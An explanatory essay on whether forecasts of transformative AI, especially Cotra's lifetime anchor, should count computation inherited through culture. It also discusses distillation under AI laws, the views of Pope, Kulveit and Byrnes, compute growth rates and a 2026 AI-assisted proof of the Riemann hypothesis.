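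The exemption for research lessons has a close parallel in human culture. When engineers learn a more efficient way to train from a failed experiment, the next model benefits from computation that is not counted in its total. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also expects its list of exemptions to change as the technology develops.

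New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally took a different approach. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Such a student took on its teacher's legal status, however few FLOP its own training had used, and the rule did not add the teacher's FLOP to the student's.

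Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed both the distillation rule and the $100 million requirement, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The enacted text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines the count in the same words.

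Neither law mentions teachers, distillation or synthetic data. The most natural reading is that a teacher's training does not count, since training a student on a teacher's outputs does not modify the teacher. It is less clear whether running the teacher to produce those outputs is part of the student's "training run". California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, which gives the state a regular chance to settle the question.

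These rules serve a different purpose from a forecast. Regulators use FLOP as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be, and they need a number that a developer can work out, preferably before training starts. A developer can easily add up its own computation but may not know how much went into another company's model. However, a well-taught student can be more capable than its own FLOP count suggests. New York's original rule dealt with that problem directly, without having to decide how much of the teacher's computation belonged to each student.

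### How human teaching differs

For each token, the teacher model in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments gives the student a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which can have tens of thousands of entries. A human teacher can't pass on her internal probabilities this way. A potter can say "too hot" or "nearly right", which tells the apprentice that some mistakes are better than others. But she can't list how likely she thinks every possible setting is, and the apprentice couldn't absorb the list if she did.

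R1's written solutions are closer to a human lesson because a person could read them. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to apply to this kind of distillation, but they didn't test it and aren't certain. So the best measurements of what teaching saves come from the form of teaching that people can't use.

Human teachers can also choose their examples. The master potter chose two firings that settled the question, whereas the teacher models in the scaling experiments gave predictions for whatever text came next. A model that chose its examples as carefully as the potter might save its student more computation than the scaling law predicts.

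The biggest difference is that culture has no single teacher. In the example, one model received all 100 units of training, and the developer knows which students learned from it. A nurse learns from her parents, dozens of schoolteachers, textbook writers and the colleagues on her ward. Those people learned from many others, often the same ones, so there is no single education whose computation we could divide among a known list of pupils. Most of them would also have grown up and gone to school even if they had never taught anyone, whereas a developer may train a teacher model only to teach students.

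## What the omission does to forecasts of transformative AI

The last two steps of the undercount argument are that anyone who builds an AI of human competence must supply all the computation that produced that competence (step 5), and that the lifetime anchor is therefore too low to forecast transformative AI (step 6). The anchor could be too low even if step 5 is false, since machines may, for reasons unrelated to culture, need more computation than Cotra allowed.

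A forecaster who agrees that the anchor omits inherited computation can raise the estimate, keep it unchanged, or count the computation of a whole society instead of one person. Steven Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm matters far more than any of these adjustments. Across these views, the compute requirement could be anywhere from less than 10^23 FLOP to more than 10^35 FLOP.

### Raising the anchor

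How much the anchor rises depends on how much of other people's computation is included. Adding one living person's equal share of the computation done by everyone who has died would raise it by about one order of magnitude. Adding the computation behind all the research in history would raise it by six orders of magnitude, and adding the computation behind all human thought would raise it by eleven.

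Cotra's evolution anchor is a precedent for counting more than one lifetime's computation, since it includes the computation evolution used to produce the human brain. It does so because nobody knows how to turn the genome's instructions for growing a brain into a working program, so developers might have to search for an equivalent. Forecasts would need to count the computation behind culture in the same way only if AI systems couldn't learn from books and the internet.

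A smaller increase is easier to defend, because developers pay for some knowledge that nobody wrote down. But a year's work by Mercor's contractors comes to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP of brain activity, only 5% of Cotra's adjusted anchor of 10^27. None of that activity runs on the developer's computers. A tenfold increase would be justified only if recovering unwritten knowledge took nine times as much computation as the rest of training. That could happen if models had to repeat a great many failed experiments, but nobody has measured it.

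### Leaving the anchor alone

The argument for leaving the anchor unchanged is that it treats people and AI alike. A person grows up with books and teachers, an AI trains on text and expert feedback, and neither compute total includes the work of earlier generations.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argues in detail that AI already has the advantage culture gave people. Pope's essay, which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, addresses the separate question of whether AI abilities will leap ahead as suddenly as human abilities did, a scenario known as the "sharp left turn".

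In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope compares how fast genes and culture accumulate information. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, while natural selection makes one adjustment to the species' genes. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, then

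1.2 × 10^9 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100,000

so culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one part in a million survived, the ratio would be about 1,000. Pope also treats an adjustment in one brain as worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, and considers this conservative because brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does. But nobody has a common scale for comparing the two. The estimate makes it plausible that culture is much faster than genes, but it doesn't show how much computation a learner saves.

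Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which lets people pass on what they learn. Other animals lose almost everything they learn when they die. Each generation does billions of steps of learning, but only small changes in its genes carry over to the next. According to Pope, AI developers don't have this bottleneck because they put most of their computation into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and keeping only a slightly better design.

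Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, so one might expect a similar leap if models could inherit their predecessors' training. Pope replies that there would be little to inherit, because each leading model uses so much more computation than the last. For example, if a developer does one run a year and each is five times as large as the one before, all the earlier runs together amount to

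1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

of the latest one. A person, by contrast, is heir to about 100 billion other lifetimes.

If Pope is right, an AI in training is more like a modern child than like the first humans, and forecasters have no reason to add the computation that went into creating culture to the lifetime anchor. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly by doing AI research or by seeking out new data for itself, but expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did.

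### How well anyone understands what culture did

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that Pope has identified what made humans different. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit notes that many animals pass on information outside their genes. Parents teach their young by example, mothers' hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave their dams to later generations. Monkeys also have "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two of the brain regions where researchers have found them, which suggests that monkeys have plenty of capacity for imitation. If passing on more knowledge was such an easy gain, it is odd that other animals didn't do it.

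Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process that runs on many brains at once and continues after they die. It discovered fire, language, and specialisation and trade. On this account, people may have become better at absorbing knowledge because culture had made that knowledge worth absorbing. Kulveit compares the mistake of reversing this cause and effect to explaining the origin of chihuahuas by saying that their wolf ancestors had an unused surplus of loyalty.

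Kulveit imagines a world where our ancestors could gain a magical advantage by reciting a particular string of 128 bits. They might have had the capacity to transmit 128 bits for a million years without finding the right ones. Progress would then be slow until someone stumbled on them, and very fast afterwards. Nobody knows whether human history was more like this or more like a gradual increase in how much people could transmit, so Kulveit thinks Pope can't use that history to rule out sudden jumps in AI.

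A commenter objects that without language, animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world through any of these channels. That is a reasonable defence of Pope's bottleneck. But someone in the same discussion answers that language is the kind of invention that could have arrived suddenly.

Kulveit also thinks AI systems have a bottleneck of their own. A person would remember a new idea someone explained to them, but GPT-4 would not retain it in a new chat. Developers can preserve some of what models work out by training on their successful attempts, but a model that carries nothing over between conversations is still more like the animals in Pope's argument than Pope allows.

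Kulveit's doubts weaken the claim that people and AI systems inherit culture in the same way, but they don't support adding any particular amount to the anchor. They may even imply earlier dates for transformative AI, because if a small missing ingredient started human culture, a similarly small discovery could suddenly improve AI.

### Counting a society instead of a person

If culture is a search by many brains, one engineer's upbringing may be the wrong benchmark. No single person can run a hospital, manufacture a computer chip and negotiate a treaty. Societies can do all three because people specialise. An AI might therefore have to match a society to transform the world economy.

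Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society needs 1,000 occupations. Their members share the first 20 years of learning and spend the other 12 on their own fields. Learning everything once would then take

20 + 1,000 × 12 = 12,020 years

or about 376 lifetimes of 32 years. If the occupations had nothing in common, it would take 1,000 lifetimes. Changing the unit would therefore raise the anchor by nearly three orders of magnitude, to between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, before any allowance for the inefficiency of machines. This method counts each skill once, so it avoids counting the same ancestors' work many times.

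Multiplying the lifetime anchor for both inefficiency and specialisation may count some learning twice. One of Cotra's reasons for the thousandfold adjustment was that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. Some of that text taught GPT-3 about medicine, law and other subjects, and no one person would master all of the fields it covered. The adjustment may therefore already include some of the computation needed for breadth. If so, a forecaster who multiplied by 1,000 for inefficiency and again by 400 for specialisation would overestimate the computation required.

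An AI may also not need to master every occupation to transform the economy. One that could do scientific research as well as the best human teams might be enough, even if it lacked unrelated skills such as hairdressing. Copies of a model could also learn some specialities after training, as people do on the job. That learning would take computation, but it would count as part of running the model, whereas Cotra's anchors estimate the computation needed to train it.

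### Putting the algorithm first

Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from human societies in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), observing that there are 8 billion copies of essentially one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can learn how. The brain design fits in a small genome and can't have changed much since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without further changes to it. Byrnes thinks the main ingredient is a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

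According to Byrnes, today's language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but limits them to existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would learn from people without simply copying them. If someone said something it didn't understand, it would notice and ask what they meant, whereas a pure imitator would learn to repeat the words.

Byrnes expects such an AI to need about a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. The reasoning is in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes puts a very conservative upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s on the computation needed to run one, a tenth of Cotra's rate for the brain. Twenty years of learning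 at that rate would take

10^14 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

which is about a sixteenth of the unadjusted lifetime anchor and less than GPT-3 took to train.

The post gives the speed of a high-end gaming card as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One card would have to run continuously for about 24 years to do all that computation. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, so developers would need either around 600 cards or an algorithm that needs far less computation than the upper limit. Even 600 cards would be a tiny fraction of leading AI companies' computing power.

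The best evidence for Byrnes's view is that human brains created culture without a teacher. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without having learned any grammatical language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar.

But Nicaragua also provides evidence that one brain is not enough. The children who created the language had one another to sign with. The four homesigners who took the counting tests had no such community, and after more than 20 years they had neither a shared sign language nor a general way to count. They presumably had the same kind of learning algorithm as the children. So what people can create without a teacher seems to depend on how many of them are together, and for how long. Farming and science took a large population many thousands of years to develop.

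Byrnes's argument therefore suggests that a brain-like AI would learn efficiently, not that creating culture took little computation. Such an AI could still avoid repeating most of that computation by reading. Whether anyone can build one is a separate question. Byrnes offers no working system, and suggested in 2025 that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

### From orders of magnitude to years

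To find out how much a higher anchor would delay a forecast, we need to know how fast developers are increasing their effective computation. This is the computation in a training run multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. If it grows by a factor of g each year, adding k orders of magnitude to the requirement causes a delay of

delay in years = k ÷ log₁₀(g)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models is growing 5× a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have been getting about 3× more efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that effective training computation grows about 15× a year. The table also shows slower rates, because few exponential trends last. The added amounts correspond roughly to a living person's share of past thought, a society of specialists, and all the research in history.

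| Growth in effective computation | Where the rate comes from | One added order | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15× a year | Training computation 5×, algorithms 3× | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10.7× a year | Astral Codex Ten's combined figure, with computation at 3.6× | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 7.5× a year | Computation 2.5×, algorithms 3× | 1.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 5× a year | Training computation alone | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
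| 3.6× a year | The combined growth that Cotra expected | 1.8 | 5.4 | 10.8 |

Even the eleven orders of magnitude for all human thought would take only about nine years at the fastest rate. That result depends more on the assumption of steady growth than on culture. To gain six orders of magnitude in 5.1 years, developers would have to make training runs about 3,700 times larger and algorithms about 270 times more efficient. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A run 3,700 times larger would take nearly 2 × 10^30 FLOP, about as much computation as human brains have done for all research to date.

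Growth in training computation could slow well before then. Developers have increased it partly by making runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. If nothing replaced the longer runs, training computation would then grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at only about 2.5× a year. The largest runs can outgrow the supply of chips only temporarily, by taking a larger share of them.

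Multiplying the two growth rates as if they were independent may also be wrong. Tom Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), explains that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. In one invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times more efficient. If computation stopped growing, developers would get less benefit from techniques like this, and algorithmic progress would slow.

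These delays apply to someone who relies on the lifetime anchor alone, but Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. Adding six orders of magnitude to that one hypothesis raises the weighted average of the exponents by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which delays the forecast by about three months at 15× a year, or six and a half months at the rate Cotra expected. Adding one order delays it by about two weeks at the faster rate. The effect on the chance of very early arrival could be larger, because the lifetime anchor is one of the few hypotheses under which a fairly small training run would be enough, though at most 5 percentage points of probability could move.

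### The error that mattered in the original forecast

Most of the error in Cotra's dates came from a much more ordinary assumption, about how fast algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares her forecast with data that the analyst John Crox collected in 2025. Cotra was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they actually improved by about 200%, or a factor of three.

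Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative model for them to improve on. According to Alexander, later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Matching AlexNet was easy compared with tasks at the AI frontier.

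Over six years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 5, and growth of 200% multiplies it by 729. The error in this one rate put the forecast off by a factor of about 150, slightly more than two orders of magnitude. Over 30 years, the same gap in growth rates would have produced an error of nearly eleven orders of magnitude, about the difference between the computation in one lifetime and in all human thought.

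Davidson's 2023 update of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. None of this involved recalculating what a human inherits. Alexander also finds that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Keeping only an anchor based on the brain and tasks lasting hours or days would barely change the result.

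Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticised the report on grounds closer to Byrnes's. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander, writing in 2026, thinks that no such AI had appeared and that larger training runs and steady improvements to existing methods explain most of the progress since 2020. Yudkowsky was still right that transformative AI would probably arrive before the 2050s. A brain-like algorithm could still appear, but even without one, AI advanced much faster than Cotra expected.

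### What models achieve with less than 10^26 FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities.

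The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out there that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. The figure is therefore good evidence about a typical leading model but not an upper limit for the whole industry.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is 100 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor, but 20,000 times smaller than the estimate for all human research and a billion times smaller than the estimate for all human thought. Like Kimi K2, models trained at this scale use far more knowledge than their builders produced.

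Better algorithms can't account for the whole difference. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, then 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as 7 × 10^28 FLOP would have in 2020. That is still only about a thirtieth of the research total and less than a millionth of the total for all human thought.

The same conversion casts doubt on the lifetime anchor. Cotra's adjusted estimate of 10^27 FLOP assumed the algorithms of 2020, so on these figures leading models passed it some time ago, and passed the later median of 10^28 too. Yet the world economy is not growing by 30% a year. Cotra was forecasting when someone could afford to train a transformative model, with economic effects to come later, so companies may just need time to put the models to use. The conversion may also overstate progress, for the reason Davidson gives, or the anchor may be too low by one or two orders of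 magnitude.

The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest increase in the anchor, but it doesn't show that culture is the reason to increase it. Models might need extra computation because they learn less from each page than people do, or because they lack practice at long projects. A forecaster could allow for either without changing the estimate of how much computation a human inherits.

### Progress beyond existing knowledge

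Culture could still affect forecasts if AI systems exhaust what they can learn from it. People have shaped their languages, textbooks and notations over many generations to make them easier to learn. If AI systems learn in broadly the same way as people, they should catch up with human knowledge quickly. Once they reach its frontier, they would have to make discoveries without that help, and progress would slow. This is one version of the "culture overhang", the idea that a large stock of knowledge is available for AI systems to exploit.

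The same stock of knowledge could also make progress more abrupt. A weak model can process every book on a subject but be unable to tell the good ideas from the bad. A slightly better model might be able to, and could then use all of the books at once. So an overhang alone does not determine whether AI progress will speed up or slow down.

Mathematics is a clear test of the prediction that AI will slow down at the human frontier. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until the model moved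 far ahead near the end. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The hypothesis was still open in 2025, when Byrnes used it in *Foom & Doom 1* as an example of a problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. He was arguing that a simple learning algorithm might exist even though nobody had found it, since some ideas are hard to discover but simple in hindsight. The proof is consistent with that argument, because the hypothesis did resist mathematicians for 167 years. But it weakens the claim that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for language models, since Claude had no published proof to imitate.

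Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, however, because a program can check every attempt at a proof. No program can check in the same way whether a reorganisation will work, or whether a new treatment will help patients ten years from now. In such fields, AI might reach the human frontier by reading and then advance only as fast as it can get results from the world. Adding the computation of past generations to the lifetime anchor would not measure the delay from waiting for those results.
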